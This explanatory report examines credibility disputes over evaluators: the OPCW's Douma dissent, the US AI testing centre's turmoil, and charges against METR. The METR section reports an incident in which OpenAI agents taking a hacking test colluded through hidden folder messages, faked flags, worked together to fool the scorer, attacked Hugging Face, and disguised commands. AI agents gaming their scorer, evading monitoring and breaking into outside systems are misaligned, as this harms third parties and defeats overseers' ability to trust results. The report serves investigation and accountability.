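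The campaign's claims went further than these documents. Henderson wrote of probabilities, but the Working Group claimed it was now "beyond reasonable doubt" that someone had staged the attack. Whelan's draft listed "a non chemical-related incident" as one possible explanation of the deaths, but Al-Bab, a website hostile to the dissenters, notes that people reported this as the draft's conclusion. Russia may also have seen Henderson's study before it appeared online. More than two weeks earlier, on April 26, Russia sent the OPCW a letter that made very similar points about the cylinders.

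The OPCW's attribution team, a separate group with authority to identify attackers, reported in January 2023. It had 66 witness statements and data from 70 samples. It also considered the Syrian and Russian claim that rebels and rescue workers had staged the incident with Western help. It concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders and the gas had killed 43 people, whom it identified by name. Syria never let the team visit the sites. When the OPCW asked Russia for evidence, Russia replied that the member states had exceeded their powers by creating the team.

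### What the chemistry showed

In his own account of the dispute, Whelan (2026) complains that the 2019 report left out how little trichlorophenol the laboratories had found. Chlorine gas can produce this chlorinated organic compound, but so can household bleach, and Whelan argued that the levels in Douma were no higher than one would expect in nature.

The OPCW's detailed reply came in the 2023 report, which compared concrete from different places in and around the apartment block.

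| Where the concrete came from | Who collected it | Chlorinated phenols found |
|---|---|---|
| Room under the cylinder | A third party, April 8 | Three and four chlorine atoms |
| Edge of the hole in the roof | OPCW team | Three chlorine atoms |
| Across the street from the entrance | OPCW team | One and two chlorine atoms |
| 20 metres west of the entrance | OPCW team | None at reportable levels |

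Natural background contamination would not normally get stronger closer to a gas cylinder. Bleach also does not easily explain the tetrachlorophenol, which has four chlorine atoms. Phenols take up chlorine one atom at a time, and the fourth is difficult to add. The chemist who advised the OPCW found no published case of bleach adding a fourth. Some wood pesticides contain tetrachlorophenol as an impurity, but their main ingredient is pentachlorophenol, which no sample from the building contained.

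A sceptic could point out that the inspectors did not collect the most important sample in the table. The OPCW had to reconstruct the sample's chain of custody from April 8 to July 24, when a designated laboratory first received it. But the inspectors themselves took a pillow cover and paint chips from the second building, and both contained tetrachlorophenol.

Conifer wood from both buildings contained trichlorophenol and bornyl chloride. According to the OPCW's chemist, chlorine gas is the only single chemical that produces both. A hoaxer would have had to fake this combination before the Douma investigation, when scientists had not yet described it.

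A laboratory also exposed wood from the apartment block to chlorine again to see how much more it would react. Trichlorophenol rose about fivefold in the pieces that had reacted most in Douma and up to a hundredfold in those that had reacted least. The pieces that had reacted most came from floor level and the others from about two metres up, as one would expect because chlorine is 2.5 times heavier than air.

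This is a good answer, and anyone who knows the chemistry can argue with it. It also addresses the complaint, made in the critics' *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission*, that the 2019 report had considered no competing explanation. But it came almost four years after that report.

### The cylinders and the toxicologists

OPCW managers first told Henderson that his study touched on responsibility for the attack, which was outside the fact-finding team's remit, and that he should pass it to the attribution team. This was a poor reason to leave the study out of the report. If someone had carried the cylinders in by hand, there might have been no attack at all. The fact-finding team had also consulted three outside experts about the cylinders. The OPCW could have replied that Henderson had not seen those experts' work, and published enough of it for readers to compare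 with his.

The attribution team later commissioned drop trials from two institutions, simulated almost 80,000 trajectories, and concluded that the cylinders had fallen from the air. It also verified a video, filmed an hour after the attack, that shows frost on the rooftop cylinder. Frost forms when compressed gas escapes quickly, so an empty cylinder planted as a prop would not explain it. Nobody can re-examine the cylinders now. Syria had promised to store them securely, but in July 2021 it notified the OPCW that they had been destroyed.

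The dissenters' best point concerned how the victims died. In June 2018 Whelan and several colleagues consulted German military toxicologists, who thought the deaths did not fit chlorine. According to Maté (2026), in *Highly protected OPCW confirms it buried critical evidence in Syria chemical weapons probe*, the toxicologists reasoned that the victims had foamed heavily at the mouth and had apparently collapsed at once, in piles in the middle of two rooms, whereas people would normally try to escape an irritating gas. The final report mentioned neither this opinion nor the meeting. Maté is a journalist who has championed the dissenters for years, but he quotes a legal filing in which the OPCW acknowledged that the toxicologists' information "was not included in the Final Report".

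For the 2023 report, a toxicologist with no earlier role in the case compared anonymous accounts from 55 people with the known effects of chlorine. The toxicologist found that the accounts were broadly consistent with very high concentrations of the gas. The investigation also offered a reason why people had failed to escape. According to UN News' *'Reasonable grounds' to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*, some residents knew that the gas was heavier than air, so they climbed towards the upper floors, where the cylinder was releasing it.

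Maté objects that this expert considered only selected witness accounts and did not address the foam. The first objection doesn't fit the OPCW's description, which lists videos and photographs among the materials the expert assessed. The second is harder to dismiss, because the Germans had treated the foam as evidence against chlorine. Maté adds that the OPCW has never rebutted the Germans' assessment or explained leaving it out. A second expert's different opinion does neither, so the OPCW has only partly answered the dissenters on this point.

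### The inquiry into the leak

In the spring of 2019, Whelan wrote to Fernando Arias, the OPCW's director-general, to protest about the missing toxicology. This was scrutiny, since he named a specific omission the OPCW could have corrected. Whelan reports that Arias's June reply addressed none of his concerns and reminded him of his secrecy agreement. When Whelan contacted two former colleagues that August, Arias's chief of cabinet told them that the director-general's instructions were "to not engage with this person". According to Whelan, the chief of cabinet had been France's representative to the OPCW when France joined the air strikes in response to the Douma incident. That was a conflict of interest, and someone without one should have handled the complaint.

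The OPCW's inquiry, published in February 2020, found that both men had broken confidentiality rules. According to the inquiry, Henderson had enlisted university professors after his team leader told him not to contact outsiders, misled the professors into thinking the OPCW had officially engaged them, and given them a USB drive containing Highly Protected material. The inquiry did not find enough evidence that either man had sent the study to the website. It did not need to decide whether the cylinders fell from the air or whether chlorine explained the deaths.

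Arias nevertheless used it to dismiss the dissent. He told member states that the two men "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence" and that their conclusions were wrong. He made the relevant argument that the team had done most of its analysis after both men stopped working on the case. But that does not explain why the report left out the German opinion, which the OPCW already had.

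Whelan appealed to the International Labour Organisation's tribunal, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. It ruled that the OPCW had denied him due process, set aside the sanctions and awarded him €20,000 in damages. Supporters announced in spring 2026 that the ruling had vindicated him, but it covered only his treatment as an employee. Even Almassian concedes, in the sympathetic account *Whistleblower Vindicated*, that the tribunal did not rule on the evidence about Douma. Still, by treating Whelan unfairly, the OPCW had given its critics a true complaint to add to their doubtful claim that the attack was staged.

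### Evidence since the fall of the Syrian government

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government has been much more cooperative with inspectors. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 suspected weapons sites. Assad's government had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW had since learned of more than 100 others that may have been involved in the weapons program. In January Table.Media's *OPCW* (2026) reported that Syria had cooperated with the attribution team for the first time, in its investigation of a 2016 attack in the town of Kafr Zeita. The team blamed the attack on the Syrian air force.

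The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) described the first destruction of chemical munitions there since 2014. By October, Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents, according to Jeles's report for the state news agency, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (2026).

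These discoveries make the Assad government's denials that it had such weapons harder to believe, but they are only indirect evidence about Douma, because a government that hid bombs could still have been innocent of one attack. The new authorities also have an interest in proving their predecessors guilty, so the documents need the same checks as any other evidence. Flight records or orders from the airbase named in the 2023 report would do far more to settle the Douma case than further proof that the programme existed.

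### Whether earlier publication would have helped

If the OPCW had published the dissent in March 2019, Russia could have quoted it from the OPCW's own report. The part on toxicology would have been especially awkward, since the OPCW did not publish another expert's view until 2023. Inspectors might also write more guardedly if they expected their doubts to become public.

But Russia was calling the attack staged before Henderson's study appeared, so secrecy did not win it over. Secrecy probably hurt the OPCW more among people who were open to persuasion. Whelan counts José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, and four former OPCW team leaders among his supporters. They would have had much less to object to if the report had included the German opinion, the team's reasons for still thinking chlorine likely, and what the team could not yet explain. Such a report might have sounded less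 certain, but the "reasonable grounds" standard can be met despite some disagreement. According to Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019), Arias said that the OPCW encourages serious internal debate. If it had published some of that debate, the leak would have revealed little that was new.

Publishing the dissent would probably have hurt the OPCW at first but helped it over several years. Nobody can test this, but the dissent embarrassed the OPCW anyway, and the organization was also accused of concealment.

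### Evaluators who sign confidentiality agreements

An AI evaluation team can split in the same way if one member is convinced that the report leaves out something important but is forbidden by contract to say so. Before testing begins, the team should agree on how a member can record a dissent and who will answer it in the published report. If the dissent depends on confidential material, a second outsider with access to that material could review the dissent and publish a conclusion. If a company may redact the report, the contract should state whether it may also redact the fact that there was a disagreement.

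Evaluators could also publish how many experts they consulted and how many disagreed, without naming anyone. If a member breaks the rules, the people who investigate the breach should not also judge that member's technical complaint, and the evaluator should answer the complaint even if it dismisses the member.

The OPCW's handling of samples is also worth copying. Two teams could separately score the same model transcripts, with a few transcripts of known content mixed in as controls. The evaluator would need to explain the controls publicly before someone leaks one. It should also keep its own sealed copy of the transcripts. The OPCW could test a copper wire from Douma years later because it had stored the wire in its own laboratory. It had left the cylinders in Syria, and by then they were gone.

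## The US government's AI testing centre, 2023 to 2026

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on President Joe Biden's instructions, to test advanced AI models. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The body has always belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the department that develops technical standards.

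In three years the centre went through three directors, came close to losing most of its staff and stopped publishing its findings about models. Critics attacked the credibility of its people mainly in two disputes over appointments. Most of the centre's other troubles came from cost-cutting, secrecy and a contest for control inside the administration.

### The objections to Paul Christiano

The institute could not compel anyone to cooperate, so it needed a reputation for neutrality that rival companies could accept. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta agreed to help it develop guidelines, but Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla did not.

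In March 2024 the technology site VentureBeat reported that some NIST employees objected to Paul Christiano's expected appointment to a senior post, and that some had threatened to resign. Its anonymous sources feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Christiano had led research at OpenAI on making language models follow human wishes, then founded the non-profit from which METR grew. The Commerce Department made him head of AI safety in April 2024.

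The objection had some substance. Christiano had said publicly that he saw a substantial chance of an AI catastrophe, and a tester who expects danger may find it in ambiguous results. But the institute had not yet published any tests of models, so nobody could point to a biased one. The sources were also anonymous, so readers could not tell whether the objectors were a handful of people or a large part of the staff. The usual remedies for a director's conflict of interest, such as selling shares or standing aside from one company's case, don't work for an opinion about AI in general. Having a sceptical colleague check the work would be a better safeguard.

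Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, made the broader charge in letters to federal agencies that year that AI specialists on loan from outside organisations were shaping policy to benefit those organisations' funders. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) later described one such case. Georgetown University kept paying Ben Buchanan while he advised the Biden White House, and the government repaid the university. His research centre at Georgetown had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic, and his wife.

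The chain from Buchanan to Anthropic has four steps, and the newspaper conceded that such ties do not show that donors dictated anyone's opinions. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The case did not involve the testing institute, but critics can link almost anyone in AI safety to a donor in a similar way, as they did on a larger scale in September 2026.

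### The threatened layoffs of February 2025

A month into Trump's second term, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts targeted employees still on probation, which usually lasts a year in American agencies. NIST's AI Safety Institute was so new that most of its staff were still on probation.

The same rule threatened the NIST team that handed out subsidies for semiconductor factories, which suggests it was a crude way to save money more than a judgment on AI testing. Howard Lutnick, the incoming commerce secretary, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier. But the administration had little sympathy for the institute's mission. Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI safety, and Vice President Vance had just called for less regulation at a summit in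 Paris. Officials may simply have seen no reason to make an exception.

Meyer quotes several advocates who warned of the damage to national security, but no official who accused the institute of bad or biased work. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks before the reports. The institute survived, but its staff had seen how little protection they had, which gave specialists who could earn far more at an AI company another reason to leave.

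### Why "safety" left the name

When Lutnick explained the new name in June 2025, he complained that censorship and regulation had long been used "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. His complaint resembled the charge against disinformation researchers but was much vaguer. He did not identify a standard the institute had written or a company it had censored, so there was nothing to check or correct. His statement is better evidence of the administration's priorities than of any fault in the institute.

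CAISI's new mission mattered more than the insult because it created a conflict of interest. Lutnick wanted the centre to "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" in AI while keeping the systems secure. Finding a flaw in an American company's product would help the centre as a tester but hurt it as a promoter of the industry.

The centre's best-known reports under its new name evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in September 2025 and May 2026. The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) praised the centre for exposing the models' security weaknesses and showing how they compared with American models. The findings may well have been right, and businesses choosing a model could use them. But they also suited the administration, so they did little to show that the centre would publish equally critical findings about an American company.

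### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. The administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, in the trade publication MeriTalk, cites a Washington Post report that officials had asked Burns to resign.

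A department official gave Mitchell a milder explanation, that the department had decided to "move in a different direction". According to her sources, Burns was still completing his onboarding when the department picked Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. Neither explanation mentions Anthropic, but the company was in open conflict with the government at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply-chain risk.

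There were reasonable grounds for objecting to Burns. The centre's director oversees tests of models from Anthropic and its competitors, and a recent Anthropic employee may have friends at the company, own its shares or hope to return. Even a scrupulous director with that background would have trouble persuading OpenAI or Google that a harsh report on their models was impartial. Burns could have recused himself from decisions about Anthropic, but it is one of the leading developers, so he would have been unable to do a large part of the job.

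Excluding everyone who has worked for an AI company would rule out many of the people who know how to test these models. A fair rule might require a new director to sell any shares in AI companies, let a deputy sign reports on the director's former employers, and promise not to work for a tested company for some years after leaving.

The timing makes bias a weak explanation on its own. Officials presumably knew where Burns had worked when they chose him, so his employment history was not news four days later. It seems more likely that someone influential objected to it. That person may have feared that he would favour Anthropic, which would be a charge against his credibility. Or they may just have disliked giving a government job to someone from a company the administration was fighting, which would be ordinary political control. The public accounts don't show which it was. The administration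 did not object to industry backgrounds in general. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes two Silicon Valley figures, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, as key architects of its AI agenda, though advising on policy is different from evaluating a company's product.

### The order to stop publishing

In May 2026 the centre expanded its work by signing agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On June 9 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on models. The centre would keep testing models and sharing its results within the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit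 at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story.

The reported motive was officials' fear that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. A public report can help an attacker by showing which model is most useful or which safeguard fails. A week earlier, Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to give the government voluntary access to new models up to 30 days before release. The order also directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA (the cybersecurity agency that disinformation researchers had worked with) to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The pause was supposed to last while officials put the order into effect.

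Security explains why the centre might withhold some details, but not everything. Evaluators can publish a general conclusion and withhold the dangerous parts, as METR did in its work on Anthropic. On June 26, Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and asked for something similar. He accepted that advanced models raise serious security problems, but wanted the centre to publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd was a Republican who supported the administration's aims, so his criticism was hard to dismiss as partisan.

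Officials also competed over who would control testing. Some thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. Axios reported that Cairncross believed the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. A public report from the centre could have embarrassed either side. This was not an attack on the centre's credibility, because officials wanted it to keep producing results and none of the accounts suggests that they had stopped believing them.

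The pause was still in place five months later. In November, an Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the centre. The longer a blanket pause lasts, the less a security review explains it, because reviewers could have cleared the harmless reports by then.

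In July, NIST announced a new platform for evaluating AI (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that the company Scale developed with the centre to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. But a published test doesn't show how the government judges a particular model.

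In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models because of concern about their offensive cyber abilities, and lifted the controls about two weeks later. Anthropic announced that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The company may have described their view accurately, but without a report from the centre, the public had only the company's account of what the government's testers thought.

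Outsiders found it hard to learn more. The White House cyber office declined to release key documents about the testing framework, despite agreeing in September to settle a public-records lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) does not mention the centre, and the period she complained about began long before the pause. Some of the department's silence about AI testing may therefore reflect how it ordinarily treats a Democratic critic.

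### Chris Fall's exit and the move towards the White House

Fall resigned on July 20 after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the department had always meant his appointment to be temporary. In the April statement that Mitchell quoted, however, the department called him the centre's "next Director", praised his scientific leadership and did not say the appointment was temporary. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no stated reason for his departure. He may have lost an argument over publication, or he may equally have left as planned. Nobody appears to have publicly questioned his honesty or competence.

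NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head of the centre three weeks after joining NIST. The department expected to announce a permanent successor within weeks but still had none in November.

By then the White House was taking closer control. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre, so a White House official already had a say in running it when he helped to stop its reports. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally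 to a White House office.

This could help the centre. Officials deciding whether to restrict a model are more likely to use a test result if the tester works nearby, and some people told the Associated Press that the change might bring the centre more prominence and money. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that reported directly to the prime minister, and this closeness did it no obvious harm. If coordination with Commerce was poor, moving a few senior people was a reasonable way to fix it.

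Critics fear that the White House will soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Readers who share that fear will discount a clean report on a company the president favours, and may see a bad report on a company he is fighting, such as Anthropic, as punishment. The centre would then struggle to convince people of findings that suited the administration, even if its scientists had done the work properly.

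An informal arrangement makes this worse because outsiders cannot see its limits. If a written rule let White House staff read a report before publication but not change its conclusions, an official who changed a conclusion would be breaking the rule. The centre's employees have even less legal protection than the vaccine advisers had. A judge used the law on balanced advisory committees against Kennedy's appointees, but that law does not apply to an agency's own staff.

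### The British comparison

The British and American governments both created their institutes in late 2023 and removed "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025. The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute that February and announced that it would no longer work on social problems such as bias and AI-generated disinformation. In most other ways, the British institute has had an easier time than the American one.

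| | US centre | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Founding | By the executive, without an act of Congress | By the executive, without an act of Parliament |
| Published findings on models | Paused since June 2026 | Continued in 2026 |
| After a change of government | New mission, three changes of leadership | Kept by the new Labour government |

The figure for the British budget is derived from the Associated Press's estimate that the American centre receives about one-eighth as much. The American centre's entire annual budget would buy between 100 and 200 unpublished software flaws at the prices quoted by the head of EquiStamp. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That is welcome, but OpenAI also has an interest in what kind of examiner the centre becomes, so it would be safer to have Congress set the terms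 than the industry.

Neither body began with a statute that protected it, so the way they were founded cannot explain why they fared so differently. The British institute survived a change of government mainly because Labour chose to keep what the Conservatives had founded. A less friendly government could cut its budget or stop its reports without showing that any of its findings were wrong. An American law would offer the centre protection if it gave the director a fixed term and required the centre to publish at least a summary of each evaluation.

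Britain's institute cannot fully replace the American one, since most of the leading developers it tests are American and give it access voluntarily. The June export controls required Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models. A similar order in the future could also cut off British testers unless it exempted them.

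## METR and the charges made against it in September 2026

After the US government's testing centre stopped publishing in June 2026, people outside government depended mostly on private evaluators and the British institute for an outside view of the most advanced models. METR was among the most prominent private evaluators. In August it published an investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's models, and in September critics attacked it. Some wanted less oversight of AI companies, while others wanted much more and thought METR too weak and too friendly with the companies to provide it.

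### METR's money and its conflict rules

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks on their own. It began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, and became a separate organisation in December 2023.

Donations pay for most of METR's work. It lists The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, as its first large donor, followed by foundations such as Packard and the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. It also earns a little from advising the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

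METR does not take money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones. But it accepts free tokens, the units by which companies charge for using their models, and uses them for evaluations and for its own research and engineering.

In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the test staff apply. They write down each potential conflict and what the person contributed to the assessment, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read all this would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

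### What the investigators found at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI brought in outside investigators while its own inquiry was still under way. OpenAI and the investigators both published their findings on August 26, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Two METR employees and an investigator from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

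The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proved it had succeeded. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal store, and some of those with impossible tasks discovered that they could leave each other messages there by creating folders. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

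Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They did not think this was enough, because they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not included that check. Hundreds of agents then worked together on ways to fool the scorer, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran.

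OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from June 26 to July 13. These limits excluded the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems and the company's response to the attack. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI, notes that agents had been using an internal message board since May 12, more than six weeks before that period began. The investigators also could not question the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had shut it down. They had far too much text to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

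OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and the company allowed 30 in the public version. It cooperated in other ways, twice inviting the investigators back to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data.

### A week in September

By mid-September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He urged the leading companies to accept embedded evaluators, naming METR as an example, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. He said Anthropic would accept them without waiting for the other companies.

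The Trump administration was already criticising people who wanted to slow AI down. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". On September 14, Trump told the head of the chipmaker Nvidia that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax. None of the remarks Scribner quotes mentions METR.

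Others did name METR. Later that Monday, Bass (2026) called on X for a congressional investigation of Anthropic and wrote that METR was on the company's payroll. On September 16, Gyges (2026), a newsletter writer, published a long critique, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which concluded that it was not. Two days later, Curi reported that a lead investigator in the Hugging Face case had a family tie to OpenAI. On September 21, Mike Benz's group, the Foundation for Freedom Online, published its report comparing AI safety organisations to the "censorship industry".

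Companies had asked before who funds AI's critics. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised its plan to restructure, including Encode and the Midas Project. It asked about their funding and any links to Musk. Both groups denied that Musk was behind them. Because Musk owned a rival company, any support he gave a critic would have been worth knowing about, but it could not have shown whether the critic was right about the restructuring.

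The September attacks may have come close together because Amodei's essay gave everyone something to respond to in the same week, which is a simpler explanation than planning. Administration officials did repeat each other's message, so their statements should count as roughly one source. Gyges should count separately, because the newsletter argues for compulsory government oversight, which the administration opposed.

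The charges do very differently on three of the tests for telling scrutiny from manufactured distrust.

| Charge | Is it true? | Does it bear on a finding? | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An investigator's spouse joined the board of OpenAI's foundation | Yes | Possibly, depending on the dates | Publishing when talks about the seat began |
| METR staff have friends at AI companies and share a building with some of their staff | Yes | Somewhat | Recusal and a separate office |
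| Staff move between companies and METR | Yes | It depends on what they then assess | Selling shares, waiting periods |
| METR is on Anthropic's payroll | No, by METR's account | It would if true | Published accounts |
| METR's donors have stakes in Anthropic | Partly | Indirectly | Donors without such stakes |
| METR's chief executive has favoured open borders | Not checked here | No | Nothing |
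| Companies control METR's access | Yes | Yes | A legal right of access |
| METR's best-known graph rests on few long tasks | Yes, in 2025 | Yes | More long tasks |

### A marriage, friendships and a shared office

According to Curi, one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Axios reported the appointment on September 9, two weeks after the investigators published their report.

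METR's reply answers only part of the charge. Boards usually talk to candidates for some time before appointing them, so the investigator may or may not have known about the possible appointment while writing the report. METR could clear this up by saying when the investigator learned of it and whether anyone reviewed the conflict.

The marriage would give the investigator a reason to favor OpenAI, but the main findings embarrassed the company. They also came from a large set of messages and transcripts, and two other people signed the report. Favoritism would be easier to hide in the choice of words or in arguments over what to redact. The marriage is therefore a reason to look harder at how the report describes OpenAI's conduct, but it gives little reason to doubt that 700 agents attacked Hugging Face.

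METR itself had disclosed, in a statement that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises METR's candour but thinks the statement understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and so might one whose boss had that kind of history with the client's managers. Gyges argues that by those standards METR might have to stop assessing Anthropic altogether.

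This comparison is fair, given that Amodei had likened METR to a bank supervisor. But neither general disclosures nor general accusations identify who worked on which assessment. That detail matters because a tester whose former flatmate runs the team under review has a serious conflict, while one who sometimes has lunch with someone in the sales department has hardly any. METR's policy requires staff to make this distinction privately for each assessment, and publishing the number of people who stood aside would let outsiders see whether the policy has any effect.

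Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. That would cost little compared with $71 million, as would moving to an office without AI company staff. If it moved, though, METR might lose some of the informal contact that helps it understand how the companies work.

### People who change jobs

Curi also reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, previously led the technical AI safety programme at Open Philanthropy, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. Open Philanthropy, the foundation backed by Dustin Moskovitz, is now called Coefficient Giving.

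Joe Bak-Coleman traced such careers across the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation groups. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, had also been a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Page Hedley, who runs a third group, Guidelight, had worked at OpenAI, at a research centre that effective altruist donors helped fund, and at one of the movement's grant-makers. Bak-Coleman argues that people move easily between companies, charities and evaluators, and that each group then presents itself as independent.

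AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that former company staff are well suited to testing models. This is true and helps explain the conflict of interest, but doesn't remove it. A researcher who has left Anthropic may still own its shares, and one who hopes to work there may hesitate to embarrass it. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate, and that rule deals with share ownership. Dealing with the hope of future employment requires something like a waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have recently assessed.

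The moves also make agreement among evaluators weaker evidence. People who trained together and share advisers can make the same mistake, even if they are all honest. If METR and Transluce reach the same conclusion, the second opinion should therefore count for less than an independent one. An opinion from an evaluator with a different background, such as a university computer security group, would add more.

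### Donors with a stake in Anthropic

Kevin Bass's version of the charge starts with Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. By Bass's figures, the shares Moskovitz put into his foundation, Good Ventures, were worth about $500 million early in 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Good Ventures funds much of the AI safety movement. Bass concludes that METR cannot risk hurting Anthropic, because METR's funders would suffer.

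"Payroll" is the wrong word for this, because Bass describes an indirect route through a foundation and METR says it has never accepted money from an AI company. METR does not name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving among its donors, though its list ends with "many others".

Gyges also found that METR's recent funding included $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to end up at METR but admits having no proof. If the grant was part of the $71 million, it made up about a seventh of the total. Gyges adds that Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

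METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its funders. The fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, so some of METR's money does come from people who have invested in a company it assesses.

It is less clear how this could affect a finding. Someone who owns shares in Anthropic would normally want good news about it, and might also welcome bad news about OpenAI, its main competitor. But these donors also pay for work on the dangers of AI, including by groups that want laws restricting Anthropic. A METR employee who wanted to please the donors could not easily tell whether they would prefer an alarming report or a reassuring one, but could easily tell which OpenAI's managers would prefer.

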